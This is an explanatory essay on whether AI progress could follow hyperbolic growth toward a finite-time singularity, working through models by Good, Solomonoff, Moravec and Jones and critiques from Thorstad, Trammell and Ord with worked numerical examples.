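# Hyperbolic growth in AI progress, and whether one self-improving system or the whole of research and industry drives it

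## What is hyperbolic growth, and what are the two questions about AI?

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink fast enough that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. Scholars have fitted hyperbolas to long-run world population, and some now apply the same mathematics to AI because AI systems have begun to do part of the research that produces better AI systems.

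The best-known version of the idea centres on a single machine. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". A rival view holds that progress comes from many AI systems, researchers, companies, chip makers and customers acting on one another. The two views differ on what drives progress. Whether progress is hyperbolic is a separate question, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

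### Three shapes of growth

A quantity x that equals 1 today and is growing by 0.25 a year can follow different paths, depending on how the yearly gain changes as x gets bigger. If the gain stays at 0.25, growth is linear. If the gain stays at 25% of x, compounding continuously, growth is exponential. If the gain rises with the square of x, so that dx/dt = 0.25x², growth is hyperbolic.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
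|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | infinite |

The hyperbolic column comes from the formula x = 1/(1 − 0.25t), where t is the number of years. It reaches infinity at year 4 because the reciprocal, 1/x, starts at 1 and falls by 0.25 every year. As the reciprocal approaches zero, x grows without limit. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. On a graph it is a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The growth rate starts at 25% a year and reaches 100% when x is 4 and 1,000% when x is 40. For the first two years, though, the hyperbola and the exponential are close enough that someone with noisy measurements could confuse them.

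One equation covers all three shapes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as the rate of change of some measure of AI capability A:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k sets the pace of growth, and the growth exponent p (r in Ord's notation) determines its shape. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and hyperbolic when p is above 1. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. At p = 1/2, for instance, A grows with the square of time.

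The same quantities determine the asymptote's date. If a quantity starts at A₀ and grows at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it must reach infinity no later than A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses this bound to separate runaway growth from growth that is merely very fast. For the example above, the bound is 1/(0.25 × 1), or year 4. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the asymptote would move to year 40. Growth would still be hyperbolic, but each doubling would be only about 7% shorter than the last, so nobody would notice for a long time.

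### What a model with an infinity in it can predict

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will go to infinity. People usually expect the model to stop matching reality before the asymptote. Exponential models of a growing population also fail eventually, when food or space runs out and the curve flattens into an S, but they are good models until then. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect hyperbolic growth in any finite system to break down too, because frictions reduce the growth rate long before the singularity.

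A hyperbola can still be useful over the range where it fits, and that range can cover a great deal of growth in a short time. Suppose that in the worked example a hard limit starts to take effect when x reaches 100. The formula puts this at year 3.96, about two weeks before the asymptote. It would have correctly predicted a hundredfold rise and been wrong only about the last two weeks. An exponential fitted at the start would have missed nearly all of that rise. By Ord's standard, such a model succeeds if it predicts a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives do. The asymptote is also useful as a date before which some force left out of the equation has to take over.

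The date of a hyperbola's asymptote is hard to predict. If the example starts at 20% growth instead of 25%, the asymptote moves from year 4 to year 5, and the value at year 3.9 drops from 40 to about 4.5. The same change moves the exponential only from 2.7 to 2.2. Waiting does not necessarily solve the problem. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a version in which improvements arrive one at a time, at random moments, and more often as capability rises. Even with every parameter known, the uncertainty about the time remaining does not shrink relative to that time. If the margin of error is a third of the remaining time when a year is left, it is still a third when a month is left.

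### Feedback loops and elasticity

When something's growth depends on its own size, the cause is generally a feedback loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define this as a system's outputs today becoming its inputs tomorrow, and they add that most technologies arguably have such loops. Faster computer chips, for example, run the software engineers use to design the next chips. Yet chip speeds have not become infinite, so the existence of a loop tells us very little, and the argument depends on how strong the loop is.

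Economists measure that strength with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. In the hyperbolic example, where the yearly gain is 0.25x², a 1% larger x makes the gain about 2% larger, so the elasticity is 2. For any power law, the elasticity is the exponent.

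Elasticities are convenient because they multiply along a chain. Cunningham and colleagues build their basic model of AI around algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing is needed to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find further improvements in the algorithms. To use invented numbers, if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the yearly output of algorithmic improvements by 0.8%, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Existing algorithms can also make the next ones easier or harder to find whether or not AI takes part. If this direct effect has an elasticity of 0.3, the two effects add up to 0.7.

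If the total is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the level rises, and progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or computers from outside. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs don't grow. If AI became twice as useful to researchers in the invented example, the loop's strength would double to 0.8, pushing the total above 1, to 1.1.

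This total is the growth exponent p, and if it stays constant at a value above 1, growth is hyperbolic. But it may not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow once machines can design better machines, as Good thought it "unquestionably" would, if new ideas get harder to find or some scarce input holds up the loop. The total could be 1.1 this year and 0.9 the next, in which case growth would accelerate briefly and then slow down.

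### Three things called "speed"

When people call AI progress fast, they may mean that AI is highly capable, that its capabilities are improving quickly, or that the systems themselves work quickly. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The level is what a system can do on a given date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a popular measure of it called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ord stresses that the time horizon is a duration, not a speed. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take twenty minutes or twenty hours to finish a task that would take a skilled person ten hours.

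Working speed is how quickly a system reads, reasons and writes. Genewein and colleagues list it among the advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, separately from memory or the ability to make perfect copies. Running a system ten times faster does not change the quality of its answers. It may well speed up research, but not necessarily tenfold, because even researchers working at machine speed have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to build chips.

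Growth is hyperbolic when its percentage rate rises as the level rises. A high rate alone does not make growth hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of AI assistance that speeds up research by a constant factor of ten, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the old pace. An exponential that used to double every 2.8 years would then double about every three months. That would be an upheaval, but growth would still be exponential, with no asymptote. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. More money, computing or human effort can make progress fast without making it feed on itself, and a loop that does amplify its own gains can begin so slowly that it looks like ordinary improvement.

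The phrase "intelligence explosion" can refer to the pace of progress or the shape of its growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Someone could consistently accept the first idea and reject the second. Li and colleagues treat the infinity in their equations as the point where the model breaks down.

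The shape of a curve can also depend on the quantity being measured, so a claim about the shape of AI progress is incomplete unless it names that quantity. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. But Elo is logarithmic, and Ord observes that the same history is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

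### Shape and driver

There are two questions about AI progress. The first is what shape its curve has, and in particular whether its percentage growth rate keeps rising. The second is whether progress comes from one AI system or laboratory working mostly with its own resources, or from a whole system of people, firms and machines. Any combination of answers is possible.

A single laboratory could in principle drive hyperbolic growth. Chan and colleagues describe a company whose AI systems do its research and improve the software they run on. These improvements enlarge the company's research workforce, which then improves the software faster. But a self-improving system can also level off. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, with each version building on the play of the last. Genewein and colleagues cite it as a case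 of recursive improvement that ran into diminishing returns.

A whole industry can grow at a steady exponential rate, as the supply of computing for AI has. By the estimates that Genewein and colleagues collect, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investors' spending on it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year for a decade. A whole economy can also grow hyperbolically, at least in theory. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) reviews a growth model in which several means of production together reach infinity in finite time, though none could alone.

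Burtsev finds the same possibility among AI laboratories. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories produces another 0.8 units there in the next development cycle, and 0.3 units at its rival through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If the laboratories were isolated, their gains would shrink with each cycle. If they are connected and each starts with one unit of improvement, each gains 1.1 units in the next cycle, and progress at both accelerates. An upward bend in the data therefore would not show who was responsible for it, and proof that every laboratory depends on the others would not be a reason to expect gradual growth.

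### What counts as a single agent

The question about the driver is ambiguous because "single agent" can mean at least three things. It may mean one program that rewrites itself. It may mean many copies of one program, and Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence could be a collective of millions of instances working in parallel. Or it may mean one laboratory's line of models, each helping to build the next, along with the staff and data centres that this takes. The term "recursive self-improvement" does not distinguish these meanings. Ord, for example, uses it both for an AI that edits its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system, and he includes cases where people still do almost all the work.

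People often switch from one sense to another within an argument. Typically, they start with Good's machine designing a better machine, then cite the scale of a modern laboratory as support. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, the computing power available to one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. That estimate is about how many copies a company could run in its data centres, using chips that others had to make. It does not show that any one program could improve itself without limit.

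The slide also happens in the other direction. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) rejects the picture of "a single, titanic mind" and argues that the next leap in intelligence will be plural and social. But a million copies of one model dividing up the work inside one company are social in that sense and are also one laboratory's system, so two authors could count the same case for opposite sides.

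The disagreement is clearer if we draw a boundary around a program, a company or an industry, and ask whether progress inside it would keep accelerating if the inputs from outside, such as chips, electricity, money, data and other people's ideas, stopped growing. For a program that edits its own code on a fixed computer, nearly all of these inputs come from outside. For a laboratory, the researchers and existing machines are inside, but new chips and most of the money still come from outside. If the boundary also includes the chip makers and the customers, the system inside it may produce the inputs that the laboratory had to get from elsewhere.

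## How does a self-improving machine produce a hyperbola on paper?

Good makes his argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper is about meaning, memory and the brain, because Good thought that designers of such a machine would first have to understand human thought better. He argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design a better one. Ord points out that the argument implicitly repeats, with the second machine designing a third and the third a fourth.

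Repeated improvement need not add up to much, however. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next manages 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, as Good said it would, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. Growth accelerates only if each improvement adds more research ability than the next improvement of the same percentage requires. Good's argument leaves out this condition, and the later mathematical models are mostly attempts to supply it.

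### Computers that speed up their own progress

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every four years. He assumed that the pace of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. If artificial computer scientists joined the human ones in equal numbers, the doubling time would halve to two years, and cheaper computing would then buy still more artificial scientists.

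Ord retells the idea in its simplest form by supposing that AI does all the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so computing speed reaches infinity at year 4. The hyperbola with an exponent of 2 in the earlier worked example follows the same timetable.

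Solomonoff's own version has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial scientists:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac, with a = (ln 2)/4

A fixed budget adds more scientists each year as computing gets cheaper (the first equation), and the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community (the second). Together, these equations make c go to infinity at a finite date for any positive R. When R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the asymptote comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold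 makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, but he still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case. He worried about his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered.

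In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that each unit added to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by a constant factor, so that V = e^W. If people alone add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-run trend of chips doubling in power every couple of years. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V² and speed follows a hyperbola.

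In the version he considered most realistic, people keep working at their old pace and computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The growth rate of V is then also 1 + V, where 1 is the rate people would achieve alone. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. About nine years before the asymptote, the growth rate is only 5% higher than people alone would achieve, so someone measuring the curve would see ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate is 55% higher three years before the asymptote, and more than ten times as high three and a half months before.

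Moravec called V = e^W, where V is computing speed and W is knowledge, "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. The asymptote remains if speed rises only with the square of knowledge, which could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to W. If V is merely proportional to W, growth is exponential and has no asymptote. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) confirmed that raising W to any power even slightly above 1 produces an asymptote at some point in the future.

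### Jones's research equation with AI labour in it

Recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort and the difficulty of coordinating people. With λ = 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is δL^λ A^(−β). With β = 0.6 and the same researchers, each doubling of A cuts this growth rate by about a third.

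A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology had grown at a steady exponential rate because the number of researchers had also grown exponentially. When L grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of L. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of doublings of A per doubling of research effort.

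To apply the equation to AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour then depends on how much computing power C is available and how efficiently the algorithms use it:

L = C × A

If A triples, the same chips can run three times as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

= δC^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β)

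= δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which we can call k. The result is the general growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with

p = 1 + λ − β

The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the return to research λ/β is above 1. Good's argument omits this condition. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, then after A doubles, keeping the same percentage growth rate requires 2^(0.6/0.8), or about 1.7, times as much research labour. The doubling supplies twice as much, so the growth rate rises. If λ is 0.5 instead, about 2.3 times as much labour is needed, so the growth rate falls.

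Solomonoff's and Moravec's models are special cases with λ = 1. If ideas never get harder to find, β is 0 and p is 2, as in Moravec's first hyperbola and Solomonoff's series, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. Moravec's weaker assumption, that speed rises with the square of knowledge, gives β = 0.5 and p = 1.5. His borderline case, where speed is proportional to knowledge, gives β = 1 and p = 1.

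The letter r stands for two different quantities in these sources. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper with the same derivation, follows earlier economists in using it for the return to research, λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so either shows whether growth is hyperbolic, but they differ elsewhere. A return to research of 2 can come from λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, which makes p = 1.4, or from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, which makes p = 1.2. From the same starting growth rate, the asymptote would be twice as far away in the second case.

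The DeepMind paper uses the term "software-only singularity", taken from earlier work, for hyperbolic growth on a fixed stock of chips. In practice the stock will probably grow, so the model is conservative in that respect. The derivation also does not assume a single mind, since L is a quantity of labour and C could be the chips in one company's data centres or all the chips in the world.

### Two worked cases

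Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 1 and tripling every year when AI takes over the research. This is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1 a year, so k = ln 3. β stays at 0.6, and only λ changes.

| Year | λ = 0.8 (p = 1.2) | Steady tripling (p = 1) | λ = 0.5 (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 220 | 27 | 17 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 81 | 38 |
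| 4.55 | infinite | 150 | 58 |

With λ = 0.8, the curve reaches its asymptote after 1/(0.2 × ln 3), or about 4.5 years. The first doubling takes seven months, and each later one takes 13% less time than the last. With λ = 0.5, the first doubling takes nearly eight months, and each later one takes 7% longer than the last. Efficiency keeps rising in this case, but by year 4 it only slightly more than doubles each year.

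The accelerating case is only about a fifth ahead of the slowing one after one year, but a thousand times ahead after four. The whole gap comes from λ, which is 0.8 in the accelerating case and 0.5 in the slowing one. The prospects of a software-only explosion therefore depend largely on how much AI researchers would duplicate each other's work. Both that and β are hard to measure.

### How far a simulation lets the run go

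Since nobody knows the exponents, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran the model many times in a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible. They varied how much AI speeds up software progress when it first automates the research, how large the return to research is, and how far software can improve before it reaches an effective limit. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

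As software approaches its limit, the return to research falls, so even a run that begins by accelerating eventually slows down. Without a limit, every run with a return that stays above 1 would go to infinity, and the model couldn't be used to estimate the size of the explosion.

The height of the limit is largely guesswork. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors said he had interviewed people about how far efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain, then asked others to review the estimates. He agreed with a reader that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would put more probability on dramatic explosions. In the accelerating case above, if growth followed the hyperbola exactly until it hit the limit, it would reach a millionfold gain after 4.26 years and a trillionfold gain after 4.53. Making the limit a million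 times higher therefore adds only about three months to the run. A simulation of this kind can be fairly informative about whether progress would speed up, but not about where it would end.

### An explosion of what?

In these models A measures efficiency, so doubling A doubles the number of researchers without making any of them cleverer. Ord concludes that the models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, and that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine both.

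More labour may be a reasonable substitute for more intelligence. Solomonoff pictured ten thousand duplicates of one human-level machine, but added that this probably understated the effect. Human scientists communicate through speech, which carries very little information at a time, while all the parts of a large machine could exchange information quickly. He expected a machine with n times the capacity of one person to be much more than n times as productive.

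But Ord's lower bound assumes that AI can already do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability and models how each can stall. If efficiency rises but the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks take up a growing part of the effective cost of research, until human researchers limit the pace. If capability rises without efficiency, AI systems can do more kinds of task, but the number of automated researchers stays fixed. Efficiency gains take the place of population growth in Jones's equation, under which a fixed population cannot sustain exponential growth.

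This goes against the usual picture, in which a machine becomes highly intelligent and that intelligence alone drives the takeoff. It also depends on the assumption that a more intelligent system contributes to research only by doing more of it. Even a completed efficiency explosion might leave gaps in what AI can do. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at work whose quality no clean algorithm can score.

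### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving systems will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human within months or, at most, years. He argues that such an ambitious claim needs strong evidence, that its proponents have not justified their assumptions about growth, and that there are several reasons to doubt it.

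One of them is that ideas get harder to find. Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute gives Thorstad's example of Moore's law. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put far more labour and capital into research. By a leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

The eighteenfold fall in research productivity looks less severe in Jones's equation. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort would have had to double only about four times to offset the fall, which implies a return to research of about 5. If chips had supplied their own researchers and nothing else had been scarce, diminishing returns of this size would not have prevented hyperbolic growth. Returns look much lower in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*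 (2025) uses growth rates of 4% a year for research effort and 1.25% a year for technology in the economy as a whole, which implies a return of only about 0.3. Whether the return for AI software is closer to 5 or 0.3 is an empirical question.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a related reply in the discussion of Harris's summary. He wrote that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that economic output can buy more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never claimed diminishing returns were decisive. They were one of his five reasons for scepticism, and he was asking for a positive argument strong enough to outweigh those reasons. He also objected that growth ten times faster than in today's leading economies, which Sevilla had mentioned,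 would be a jump to a higher rate rather than a rate that keeps rising.

Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks is harder to fit into the equation. AI progress needs improvements in several components, and any one that is hard to improve can delay progress in the rest. Jones's equation has a single kind of research input, so the derivation of p does not account for a second one that stays scarce. Assuming a constant exponent above 1 also rules out physical limits and the rising cost of packing more transistors into a chip.

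He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential gains in hardware have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The strength of this evidence depends on the scale used to measure performance, as the earlier example of chess ratings showed. The argument also does not rule out the labour explosion, which requires only that the same chips run more researchers. But it does count against inferring a millionfold gain in intelligence from a millionfold gain in efficiency without further argument.

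Thorstad then turns to the arguments in favour. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap in Good's argument with a "proportionality thesis", that every increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported it with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person but designed something enormously more important. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the thesis holds at some levels of intelligence, while an explosion needs it to keep holding as intelligence rises. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design the computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued from the premise that a roughly constant design effort doubled computer capacity every 18 months, but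 the eighteenfold fall in research productivity contradicts this.

These criticisms succeed against Chalmers and Bostrom, but they are weaker against the models that include β from the start and ask whether λ is larger. Thorstad also argues against something narrower than hyperbolic growth. Sevilla objected that Thorstad did not distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one that is still hyperbolic. A hyperbolic curve with an exponent close to 1 can take decades to rise dramatically.

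Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from evidence on past algorithmic progress that the software feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns without any additional chips. They also find possible, though undemonstrated, workarounds for two practical bottlenecks: the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the large amount of computing that experiments often need. The generation time, or the length of each trip around the loop, raises further difficulties.

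### Can ever more researchers work at once?

The newest objection concerns λ. In Jones's equation, multiplying the number of researchers by a given factor always has the same proportional effect on the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, ten thousand times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast, and a big enough workforce can produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, considers this implausible. He argues that a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers worked on it. They would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds, and each round could start only after the previous one had finished.

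AI research has the same problem in two forms. Training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten any single experiment. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. They can't try every possible model at once, because even if each parameter took only one of two values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, more than anyone could store, let alone test.

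Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work, such as a simulator that allows many tests at once or software that manages teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. If the technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the usual result holds. If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than the inputs, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

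*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might begin with the tasks that are easiest to divide. Each further batch of researchers would then help less, which would make λ fall over time. In the worked cases, if λ started at 0.8 and fell below 0.6, growth would be hyperbolic for a while and then slower than exponential, even with no change in how hard ideas are to find.

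The objection weakens the usual way of estimating whether an explosion would happen. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, the return to research has been above 1. In Jones's equation, that is enough for an explosion, but in Trammell's model it is necessary and not sufficient. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so past data can't show whether the limit would hold back progress once automation ended that shortage.

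Trammell grants defenders that the switch from human to machine researchers could bring a large jump in how many can work together, because new copies of an AI system can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. But this jump would raise the ceiling only once. He also accepts that AI could speed up research in ways unrelated to the number of researchers. Designers could eventually make AI researchers more varied in their thinking than a human team, though today's copies of a model share the same biases. AI systems also won't leave to found competitors, as human researchers do, and they could develop better research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running.

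The most developed of these replies concerns taste, or experimental judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) compared the taste of AI systems with that of human experts and fed the result into the AI Futures Model, a simulation by a group of AI forecasters. In that model, improvements in taste alone can make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. This "taste-only singularity" occurred in 51% of simulations under one forecaster's parameters, and in 88% with TasteVal's estimate that taste improves faster. The researchers call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts, and they had to make assumptions about the components of taste they did not measure. Better taste would reduce the number of experiments a project needs but not the time each one takes.

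Researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling on parallel work could rise, according to Trammell. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experiment would have to separate the effect of agents duplicating each other's work from that of the remaining improvements getting harder to find. If it could, it would show the group size at which extra agents stop helping, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

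## Must growth faster than exponential reach a vertical asymptote?

Growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date. The equation dA/dt = kA^p does not allow this, because an exponent above 1 always gives a hyperbola and an exponent of 1 or less gives growth no faster than exponential. Ord shows that this restriction comes from the choice of equation. He first replaces the power of A with an arbitrary function, which allows a narrow range of growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. He then replaces smooth growth with steps that each take time, and the range becomes very wide.

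### Adding up the time to infinity

Suppose A grows at a rate that depends only on its level, so that dA/dt = f(A). The next small gain, dA, then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of the asymptote:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Suppose A grows at rate f(A), which stays above zero. A reaches infinity at a finite time t* if the integral of 1/f(A), from A's current value to infinity, is finite. Otherwise, A remains finite at all times. Mathematicians call this test the Osgood condition, and Jafari and colleagues use it to rule out runaway growth.

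A hyperbola passes the test because its doubling times shrink by a constant percentage, which gives them a finite total. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. With time in years, natural logarithms and a starting value of A = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41 and the hundredth less than four days. But the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n years, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum, so A stays finite at every date. A hundred doublings take 4.6 years and a million take 13.8. The solution is A = 2^(e^t), which is called doubly exponential growth because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

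Such an equation could describe AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of its number of colleagues, because ideas spread weakly between them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to a power of A for much the same reason, and because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But merely raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 restores the asymptote, about 100 years away in this example. Ord accepts that researchers duplicating each other's work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow range between exponential growth and an asymptote. If only smooth equations mattered, he would treat the case as an interesting footnote.

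### Loops that take time

Real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation usually describes such short steps well enough, but when an AI system helps to build its successor, each step may take months or years.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each trip around the loop adds A² to it. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time in years, A reaches infinity at year 1. If each trip takes a year instead, A is only 2 at year 1, then 6, 42 and 1,806 in the next three years, about 3.3 million at year 5 and 11 trillion at year 6. This is doubly exponential growth again, but A is finite in every year because it has had a finite number of gains, each of them finite. That would still be true with a faster-growing rule or shorter loops, as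 long as each loop took some minimum time, even a second.

An asymptote is possible only if the generation time heads towards zero. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive trips take, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains they bring. A has a vertical asymptote if and only if

- the times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up without bound.

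To reach a vertical asymptote, A must grow past every level in a finite time. Each trip adds only a finite gain, so this takes infinitely many trips. Their times must therefore have a finite sum, and their gains must have an infinite sum.

If generation times shrink too slowly, growth has no vertical asymptote, however large the gain in each generation. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth trip around the loop takes 1/n years, say, and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes a number 620 digits long in just over two years, but the curve has no asymptote because the trip times have no finite sum. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This curve has an asymptote after about 100.6 years, but a year before then A has reached only about 460. The curve without an asymptote grows far faster over any period that people could care about.

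The theorem is about generation time, which is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with yearly loops, the average doubling time falls from a year to about 17 days by the sixth year, while the generation time stays at exactly a year. Growth whose doubling time keeps falling towards zero is super-exponential, but it may or may not reach a vertical asymptote.

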